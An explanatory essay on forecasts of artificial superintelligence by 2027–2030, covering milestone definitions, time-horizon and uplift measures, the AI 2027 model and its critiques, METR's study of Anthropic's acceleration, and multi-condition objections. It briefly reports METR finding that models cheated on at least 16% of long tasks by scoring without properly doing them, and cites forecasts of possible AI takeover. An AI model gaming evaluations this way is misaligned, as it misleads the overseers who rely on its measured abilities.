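# Forecasts of Superintelligence Within a Few Years and the Conditions They Depend On

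## What the forecasts say and what their terms mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would be better than the best human experts in essentially every intellectual field. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most or all intellectual work about as well as people can. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability are called timelines. Research groups, newsletter writers and podcasters publish them, and in late 2026 several treated 2027 as a serious possibility.

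The shortest timelines became even shorter in November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), people who fear an AI takeover used to place the worst danger perhaps a decade away and now place it within the next few years. The immediate cause was a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, which found that AI development at the company Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before.

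A standing objection to these forecasts is that superintelligence by 2029 or 2030 requires many separate developments to succeed on time, so it is less likely than it looks. Whether the objection holds depends first on what the forecasters claimed. One forecaster may use "2027" for the arrival of a machine that does AI research, and another for the arrival of a machine that does every kind of intellectual work.

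### The milestones

Much of the current vocabulary comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. It divides progress toward superintelligence into stages.

The earliest relevant stage is the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this stage as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Because the definition depends on this hypothetical choice rather than a count of tasks, an AI could qualify even if it failed at some kinds of programming that good engineers find easy, as long as the company would lose more by giving up the AI than by losing the engineers.

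Programming is only part of AI research, which also involves deciding which experiments deserve scarce computing time, interpreting the results and dropping ideas that lead nowhere. The term "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) covers that work too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Because the comparison is with people working without AI, a company with an SAR could still find that its human researchers add something when they work alongside it.

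Neither milestone requires any skill outside AI development, but top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) must beat top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work. The last milestone is superintelligence, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition is stricter than most, and it differs from TED-AI in requiring AI to be much better than the best humans, not just better.

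The takeoff is the time it takes to get from AI that can automate AI research to superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, expects it to be short. He argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that a company with an SAR would use it to build better AI and would quickly end up with TED-AI or superintelligence. His prediction doesn't follow from the definitions, so a forecaster can accept an early date for an SAR and still expect a long wait afterwards.

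Outside the AI Futures Project, people use "superintelligence" more loosely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field. That is close to TED-AI and falls short of the project's definition of superintelligence. Mowshowitz at one point applies the word to both an SAR and TED-AI.

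Two forecasts of "2027" can concern different events, even when the same people make both. Lifland and colleagues consider an SAR likely in 2027, but give about even odds (35–65%) of TED-AI before 2028. Reporting their post as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027 mistakenly applies their SAR date to a different milestone.

Which of two forecasters gives the earlier date can also change between milestones. In the discussion of *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, one participant found their dates close to those of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, but somewhat earlier for the automated coder and somewhat later for TED-AI. The two forecasters differ more about how much work remains after AI takes over programming than about when that will happen.

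What AI can do also differs from what people use it for. One forecast discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In its author's central case, it takes most of another decade before AI actually does half of such jobs. AI can therefore reach milestones of ability well before employment figures show any effect.

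### Medians, modes and assumptions

Forecasters who are uncertain when superintelligence will arrive commonly summarize their range of dates with the median or the mode. The median is the date with a 50% chance of arrival before it, and the mode is the single most likely date. The two can be years apart for the same forecast. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance to arrival in 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029, and scatters the remaining 40% over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, because the cumulative probability is only 45% by the end of 2028 and passes 50% during 2029.

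*AI 2027* is the best-known case. By the time it came out, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the runaway phase of AI improving AI) had moved to 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Scott Alexander explains that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, but much of the later commentary left that out.

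The mode tends to fall before the median because the distribution is skewed, since arrival cannot come earlier than today but could come much later. A member of the AI Futures Project adds that, in the project's model, computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly in later years, so the probability not assigned to the near years is spread across a long tail.

A forecast's assumptions matter as much as the choice of average. Lifland and colleagues forecast an SAR in 2027 assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given another, and it differs from the overall probability of an SAR in 2027. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give a 60% chance of an SAR in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2027. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, so an SAR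 in 2027 goes from likely to unlikely even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed. The condition might not hold, since Lifland and colleagues themselves call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development.

Forecasts of later dates can be conditional too. Suppose a second invented forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a median date of 2060 if it does. This forecaster sees a 40% chance of AGI by 2060 (half of 80%), so the unconditional median falls some years later.

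### Two measures of progress

Most short forecasts extrapolate from one of two measures, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and finds the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, or 80% for a stricter figure. A 50% time horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The model itself may finish those tasks in minutes.

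The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate and the kind of task. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expected 50% time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the researcher expected something more like hours or days. The writer Ramez Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tasks a computer can mark as passed or failed are tidier than real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons there.

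The AI Futures Project's model originally used METR's time horizons to predict when the automated coder would arrive, but the group has its own doubts about the measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about how far the trend is superexponential, meaning that each doubling needs less additional computing power than the last, and the answer can shift the predicted date enormously. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies.

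The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It can track progress for longer than a single test can, because harder tests can be added once all models pass the existing ones. Forecasters look mainly at how many points the score rises per year. METR's study used Anthropic's own version, the AECI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the yearly gain as about 15 points before October 2025 and about 29 points since. Like the time horizon, the index is biased towards work with clear goals and checkable answers, because most of its component tests are of that kind.

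The slope also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the publicly released models alone could still be read as showing that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. An index point, unlike an hour of skilled work, has no meaning outside the index, so a forecaster converting a score to an SAR must assume how much research ability each further point adds.

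### Forecasts as of November 2026

The table sets out the main current forecasts with their conditions.

| Forecaster | Milestone or event | Date or probability | Assumption | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 10 November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Apparently the same | 10 November 2026 |
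| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | None attached | 13 November 2026 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months | None attached | 13 November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None attached | 18 November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | Something close to a superhuman AI researcher | Would be surprised not to see it by the end of 2028 | No action to slow development | 18 November 2026 |
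| Paul Christiano, in Mother Jones | Disaster with very many deaths, or overthrow of the government | "Reasonable chance" within six months | None attached | November 2026 |
| Paul Christiano, as summarised by Mowshowitz | Takeover by AI | Possible within 6–12 months | Present pace of progress | November 2026 |

"Likely" in the first row means more than 50%, so the AI Futures authors' medians for an SAR fall no later than the end of 2027. These medians reflect their overall judgment, but the methods behind it give dates more than a year apart. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the acceleration they infer from METR's study. Extrapolating AI company staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The authors published in haste because of the subject's urgency and warn of possible modelling errors, but they think it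 very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusion.

Mowshowitz's figure differs only slightly from theirs, though he presents it as a disagreement. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at "not so far under 50%", and if nobody acts to slow development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Patel's forecast is similar but less precise about dates. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and reach expert level in every other field soon after.

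Christiano's entries need more care because the forecasts that drew attention are about danger rather than when superintelligence will arrive. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, set out his views in a personal capacity in November 2026, in three days of talks (the Hinton Lectures) and an interview with Patel. He expects very rapid progress very soon and calls for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. A "reasonable chance" of catastrophe within six months is not a median estimate of when anything will happen. Someone who put the probability of takeover within a year at 10% would have good reason for alarm but would still expect it not to happen. His statements are therefore not a prediction that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, although they would make little sense from someone who thought it was decades away.

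AGI usually means AI that can do most or all intellectual work, which is much broader than what an SAR must do. Forecasts of AGI are therefore best compared with those of TED-AI. The 25% chance of AGI by 2027 discussed on Astral Codex Ten is lower than the 35–65% for TED-AI, but comparing it with the forecast that an SAR is "likely" would exaggerate the disagreement.

### Disagreement among the worried

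Much of the argument over short timelines is among people who fear AI. Mother Jones reports that even among those who worry about AI catastrophe, the view that extreme danger could arrive within months is an outlier, and the consensus is still that a few years is more likely. Mowshowitz thinks that superintelligence built in 2027 would probably go badly, but he fears that some of his allies have overreacted and now treat a 2027 arrival as the baseline. He is just as critical of anyone who gives it no meaningful probability.

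An earlier exchange shows the same division. Anthropic had predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher expected it to be clear by mid-2027 that this prediction was wrong, but still foresaw very impressive systems that might roughly double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies. On that view, AI could double engineering speed and still be far from automating research. The piece predates METR's study, so it may not reflect the researcher's current view.

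The evidence behind the November forecasts is disputed. Anthropic redacted much of what METR relied on, and OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she has also asked for far more and far better evidence than anyone outside the companies has seen. Naam argues that the gap between the forecasts and real work is growing every month. He still calls the capabilities of current systems impressive, and several of the other critics in Mother Jones' account accept that AI could surpass people in many fields. They doubt that advances in AI research will speed up further advances quickly enough to advance every other field too.

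## The argument for superintelligence within three or four years

The reasoning behind the short forecasts is about sixty years old. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, opens Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) with Good's passage. Good's passage has no date in it. Aschenbrenner and later forecasters get their dates by adding measurements of how fast AI is improving, and their argument goes roughly like this:

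1. The measured ability of AI systems has grown exponentially for years.
2. If the growth continues, AI will soon be able to do the programming at AI companies, and then the rest of their research.
3. A company with one such AI can run an enormous number of copies, which work day and night and faster than people.
4. The copies improve AI so quickly that years of ordinary progress take only months.
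5. Progress on that scale carries AI from the level of the best human researchers to superintelligence.

*AI 2027* puts dates to these steps. In Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Aschenbrenner, whose timeline was a little longer, thought the models of 2026 or 2027 might be early versions of an automated researcher, with full automation and a tenfold speed-up by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. Patel, who also expects superintelligence by 2030, argues mainly by analogy with AI's rapid advance in mathematics.

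### Why only AI research needs automating

"We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness. He is answering sceptics, who often object that AI will struggle for a long time with some kinds of work, such as robotics or biology research that needs laboratories and experiments on people. An AI researcher works entirely on a computer, reading papers, thinking of questions, writing the code for experiments, interpreting the results and starting again. Aschenbrenner adds that some of the biggest advances of the previous decade were simple tricks, and one amounted to fixing a bug. Extrapolating from the systems of 2024, he thought AI could easily match or beat the best people at this job by the end of 2027.

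If Aschenbrenner is right, far fewer things must go well before the feedback begins. Robots and laboratories are not among them, because the AI that comes out of the explosion would deal with them afterwards. But a forecast of superintelligence still needs AI to become expert in every field eventually, so his claim only postpones that requirement. It also makes the forecast depend heavily on automating one job, AI research, almost completely. Aschenbrenner accepts that once a company automates 70% of its research, the remaining 30% will soon hold it back, and he guesses that the hardest tenth of the job could add a couple of years.

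He estimated the number of copies from the number of AI chips he expected companies to own. By 2027 he expected tens of millions of chips, enough to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, or about a million copies at 100 times human speed. When he wrote, a leading AI company had a few hundred researchers. The calculation assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one) and that the cost of producing a token with the best models stays roughly level.

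Even so, Aschenbrenner expects the extra labour from automated researchers to speed up progress only about ten times. By his estimate, better algorithms had been cutting the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Ten years at that rate would bring a hundred-thousandfold gain in efficiency, which he thinks automated researchers could achieve in a year or less.

Progress rises so much less than labour because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the copies would have no more of it than people had. He regards this as the most important bottleneck, but argues that the copies would use computing power better. They could test ideas on small models first, avoid wasting runs on bugs, and develop a better sense of which experiments are worth doing. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that getting experiments right first time would reduce the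 computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. A saving of that size makes a tenfold speed-up conceivable, but the figure is an informal estimate by a few people about AI researchers that don't exist yet.

According to Alexander's account in *ai 2027*, most AI researchers surveyed for the scenario said their work would go somewhat faster with many AI helpers and the same amount of computing power. The scenario gets from there to an intelligence explosion by having small gains compound.

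Aschenbrenner says the best counterargument he has heard came from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, so if extra research effort speeds up progress so dramatically, they ought to contribute more to the leading companies' progress than they do. This may be because academics have far less computing power than the companies. If so, their record is evidence that research labour achieves little without computing power.

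### From a time horizon to a date

Aschenbrenner wrote before METR published its time horizons. Forecasters who extrapolate them need the present horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon an AI would need to take over the work. Dividing the required horizon by the present one and taking the base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time until an AI reaches the required horizon.

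METR's Frontier Risk Report covered the month to mid-March 2026. According to the summary in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), the best public model had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 61 hours, and METR thought the companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. The table starts from 16 hours in mid-March 2026 and uses a work-month of 167 hours and a work-year of 2,000 hours.

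| Required 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 13 to 14 months, spring 2027 | 24 months, March 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months, July 2028 | 49 months, April 2030 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 34 months, January 2029 | 60 months, March 2031 |

Both doubling times come from METR's data. METR's original estimate was seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. When METR updated its tasks and added newer models in early 2026, the trend looked much faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, puts it closer to tenfold a year but expects the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. This is because companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That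 use can grow very quickly while it is a small share of a company's computing budget, but once it is a large share, it can grow little faster than the budget itself.

The last column therefore applies if the fast trend is temporary, and for a work-year the two columns differ by 21 months. An error in the doubling time affects every remaining doubling, so it shifts the predicted date more when the target is further ahead. Mowshowitz similarly argues that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date dramatically.

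The required horizon is the least certain of the three numbers because nobody has seen an AI replace a company's programmers. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of it from three years to one in April 2026 because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes only 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast forward by about six months if horizons double every four months and eleven if they double every seven. A tenfold mistake about the requirement would shift the forecast by 13 months at the faster rate. The forecast is therefore fairly robust to a bad guess about the required horizon, provided that some finite horizon is enough.

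Kokotajlo's estimate is for tasks that AI completes with 80% success, so it starts from a shorter horizon. METR put the internal models' 80% horizon at three to four hours. Starting from three and a half hours and doubling every four months, AI would reach tasks of one work-year in about 37 months, in April 2029, and three work-years in October 2029. Kokotajlo also shortened his doubling time in April, from 5.5 months to 4. In this simple calculation, that change brings the three-year target forward by 16 months, while lowering the target to one year saves only six. The AI Futures Project reported that his median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median is earlier than April 2029 because in his model progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the work.

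Cheating may have inflated the measured horizon. Metavert reports that METR reviewed the models' successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, because the model had found a way to score without properly doing the task. An inflated starting point would have a limited effect by itself, since halving the horizon to eight hours would delay every date in the table by one doubling time. It would be a bigger problem if models cheated more often on longer tasks, because part of the measured growth would then come from increased cheating.

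In Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (May 2025), Steve Newman concluded that METR's study revealed little about when AI could replace most workers and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. METR needed three different sets of tasks to plot six years of models on one trend line, because no single test was easy enough for the early models and hard enough for the recent ones. The tasks range from those that take a programmer a few seconds to those that take an expert a working day. The faster growth since Newman wrote has weakened his conclusion about aggressive forecasts. His conclusion about replacing most workers still applies to anyone who reads a date for AGI directly from the chart, but it applies less to forecasts of the automated coder, because METR's tasks resemble the work it would do.

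### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027* came with its own forecasting model, whose target was more demanding than the automated coder. Its *Takeoff Forecast* defines this target, a "superhuman coder," as an AI that a company could run on 5% of its computing budget, with 30 copies for each of its human researchers. Each copy would finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best programmer. The definition doesn't require the AI to choose which experiments to run.

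The forecast for this milestone comes from a simulation. Each uncertain input, such as the doubling time or the required horizon, had a range of plausible values. The computer picked one value from each range, calculated a date, and repeated the process many times, and the spread of dates became the forecast. This method shows how uncertainty about the inputs affects the result, but it can't test whether the equations are right, because every run uses them.

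In many of the runs, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model that objected to this curve in particular. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24, and the total never exceeds 40 months no matter how many follow. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it began at 16 hours or at one second.

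The starting point still affects when the curve reaches a finite target, but much less than it should. From 16 hours, the shrinking doublings reach a work-year in about 21 months, compared with 28 if every doubling took four months. From one minute, an ability almost a thousand times lower, they reach it in about 33 months. The weaker AI is only a year behind, but with steady four-month doublings it would be more than three years behind. A forecast that depends so little on what AI can do today is mostly a product of the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If each took 5% less time instead, the horizon would become infinite after 80 months.

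Lifland replied for the authors, accepting some of titotal's criticisms and revising the model, but he defended the general shape of the curve. An AI that can do anything a person can do, however long it takes, has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI ever exists, the curve must reach infinity at some date, which steady doubling would never do. Each doubling in task length may also require fewer new skills than the last, since someone who can manage a six-month project can probably manage a one-year project. These are good reasons to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but they don't justify choosing 10% over 5% or thinking the steepening has already begun.

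The group has since moved much of the way towards titotal's position. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which replaced the *AI 2027* model, put full automation of coding about three to five years later, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Disagreement about the steepening is also one reason the group now relies less on time horizons. In the AI Futures Project's update of August 2026, Lifland added that 2030, his own earlier median for the superhuman coder, now looked closer to the truth than the old model's date of December 2028.

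### Coding speed-up and revenue

The AI Futures model covers the path from today's AI to superintelligence. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding and later more of the research, which makes effective compute grow faster. The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute it takes to train an automated coder. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has estimated this in three ways, using time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue.

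It gives most weight to the speed-up, or uplift. An uplift of 1x means no help, so it tracks the amount above 1 and assumes that this amount doubles at regular intervals. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for the automated coder. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

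The choice of target affects the forecast less here than it does with time horizons. The full model's median for the uplift at that point is 32x, and using it instead of 20x adds less than four months. Uncertainty about the present uplift matters more. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, and starting from it with the same doubling time would move the date to spring 2030.

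The growth rate comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken at face value, that means a doubling about every two months. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The later survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually strong for its date, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months because colleagues he trusts thought growth was slower.

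The authors fit a curve between the leading AI developer's annualised revenue and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score. They then guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder, and use the curve to find the matching score. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, as well as on AI capability. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the authors assume that growth will soon slow, with a median of five to seven times a year.

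All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before setting his own values for it. The agreement is also not evidence about how long it would take to get from the automated coder to superintelligence.

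For that stretch the model relies on estimates of how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. In August the group also began to account for the time needed to train a new model before a better algorithm can take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters then use their own judgement to adjust the model's results before publishing them. Brendan Halstead thought the results were too certain and lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He also set a six-month minimum for the takeoff in a quarter of the simulated runs, to allow for delays that the model leaves out.

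### What METR's study measured

Until November 2026 there was little outside evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. METR then published its findings from eleven weeks spent examining Anthropic's records and interviewing its staff. The main result, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's contribution alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as before.

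That supports one part of the argument, the claim that AI can already speed up the work of making better AI. The evidence comes from one company, where people still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants. The size of the effect is less certain. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index measures easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline, may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. The gap between 12 times and 1.9 times also suggests that little of an individual's speed-up, even if real, reaches the company as a whole.

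The result surprised forecasters of AI progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x that year. Lifland and colleagues report that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7x by November at less than 4%.

Their median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher comes only from the runs that matched the new figure. Discarding the rest is reasonable if the model's equations are sound. But the date depends on a small group of runs that they had considered very unlikely, and the equations may be wrong in a model that has just missed by so much. When they also required the runs to show a 1.2x speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because that pattern implies slower growth than most of the matching runs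 had. The same update includes simpler extrapolations that don't use the full model. Extending the recent growth in research taste along a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI handles gives late 2027. Neither assumes any further acceleration.

Even if METR's estimate is exactly right, the speed-up falls well short of an intelligence explosion. At 1.9 times the old pace, ten years of progress take a little over five years. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on them taking one year or less, and no company has yet seen a speed-up close to that. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and had little confidence in this finding. The 100 million copies are also still hypothetical. Companies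 may well have enough chips to run them, but the copies would be useful only once an AI could do the research.

The step from automated research to superintelligence has the least evidence. Aschenbrenner compares the expected gain to the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models of 2019 and 2023, which he likens to the difference between a preschool child and a smart high-school student. He imagines a gain of the same size starting from an expert researcher. Nobody knows what that would look like, and time horizons can't measure it because they are based on how long a task takes a person, which is undefined for tasks no person can do. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year. The model assumes a software-only singularity, in which better software keeps speeding up the search for still better software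 without more chips.

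## The objection that many conditions must hold at once

A reader can find every step of the argument for a short timeline plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. Superintelligence arrives by 2029 or 2030 only if AI learns to do research, that research speeds up further research, the gains spread to every intellectual field, and nothing interrupts the work. If five such conditions each had an 80% chance of being met in time, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all five would be only 33%. At 90% each, it would be 59%.

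The deadline makes the objection stronger. Someone could be nearly certain that each development will happen eventually and still doubt that all of them will happen by 2030. Some developments also have to come in order. AI must be able to do research before it can take over research, so a two-year delay in reaching that point uses up half or more of a three- or four-year forecast.

Rapid progress in one area therefore doesn't answer the objection, because showing that AI is getting better at programming deals with only one of the conditions. People who raise the objection aren't necessarily sceptical of AI in general, and some of them work on it.

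### Newman's four requirements

In *When Decades Become Days*, Steve Newman examines the assumptions behind *AI 2027* and lists four requirements for superintelligence on a short timeline.

One condition is that AI massively accelerates its own development. By the end of the *AI 2027* scenario, AI research moves 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI, which is nearly seven years of progress a day. Newman shows how smaller gains could multiply to that figure. AI might choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid the bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment. He considers any one of these gains a remarkable achievement. But Aschenbrenner's argument for a short timeline requires only a tenfold speed-up, so it could hold even if a 2,500-fold one proved impossible.

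AI must also become well-rounded. Current models are very good at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others that seem no harder. Newman's example is radiology, where models beat the average radiologist at many kinds of image analysis but can't do a radiologist's job. Lifland told him that large coding projects would force AI to learn judgement, such as how to approach a problem and when to give up on a bad idea, and that this judgement would carry over to other work. If it doesn't, Newman thinks companies would find it harder to build an AI that can do every part of AI research, and would then need more time to extend its abilities to other fields.

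*AI 2027* requires all of this progress to happen in the lab, because its pace leaves little time to discover problems through real-world use. Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, goes back about 20 years, and its engineers have improved the cars largely by watching them on real roads. When Waymo rented a car park beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, nobody foresaw that the idle cars filling it at night would honk incessantly at one another. On the *AI 2027* timeline, AI would have to become superhuman at business strategy without much chance to run a business, and at biology with little help from biologists.

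Finally, people must start the process themselves. The scenario's superhuman coder speeds up progress fivefold, but Newman points out that engineers spend much of their time on work other than coding. If AI did 80% of their work instantly, they would still have to do the other 20%, so their output could rise at most fivefold. Progress would speed up by less, because it also depends on computing power and data. To speed up progress fivefold, AI would therefore have to do well over 80% of the work or choose experiments better than the experts do, and people would have to build that AI without dramatic help from earlier AI.

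METR's findings at Anthropic have since weakened this last doubt. If AI alone has made progress there about 1.7 times as fast, people are no longer starting the process without AI's help, although 1.7 is still far below 5.

Newman adds a "bonus fifth" assumption, that basically everything will have to go right. No missing ability can require a difficult breakthrough, and there can be no major geopolitical disruption. He expects surprises to delay a complicated project more often than they speed it up, and people tend to underestimate the delay even when they know they do this. He also cites a rule from the Google engineer Jeff Dean that large computer systems generally need a redesign each time they grow a hundredfold. The *AI 2027* model includes an allowance for unexpected delays, but Newman doesn't know whether it is large enough.

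Newman gives no probabilities, and assigning one to each requirement and multiplying them would be a mistake, because the requirements overlap. An AI good enough to start the process by hand would already have made much of the progress towards accelerating its own development, and learning without real-world feedback is part of the difficulty of becoming well-rounded. Newman's list is more useful as a guide to where the forecast could fail. He accepts that the *AI 2027* team has a strong record of predictions.

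### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the fullest numerical version of the objection. At the time, Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who has a doctorate in applied physics, was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote it for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

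The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and take human cost to mean $25 an hour. They also require that companies have deployed it at scale by 2043. They name ten steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones succeed. The last column below shows each probability multiplied by all those above it.

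| Step, by 2043 | Probability if the earlier steps succeed | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| People invent a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and make them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
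| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
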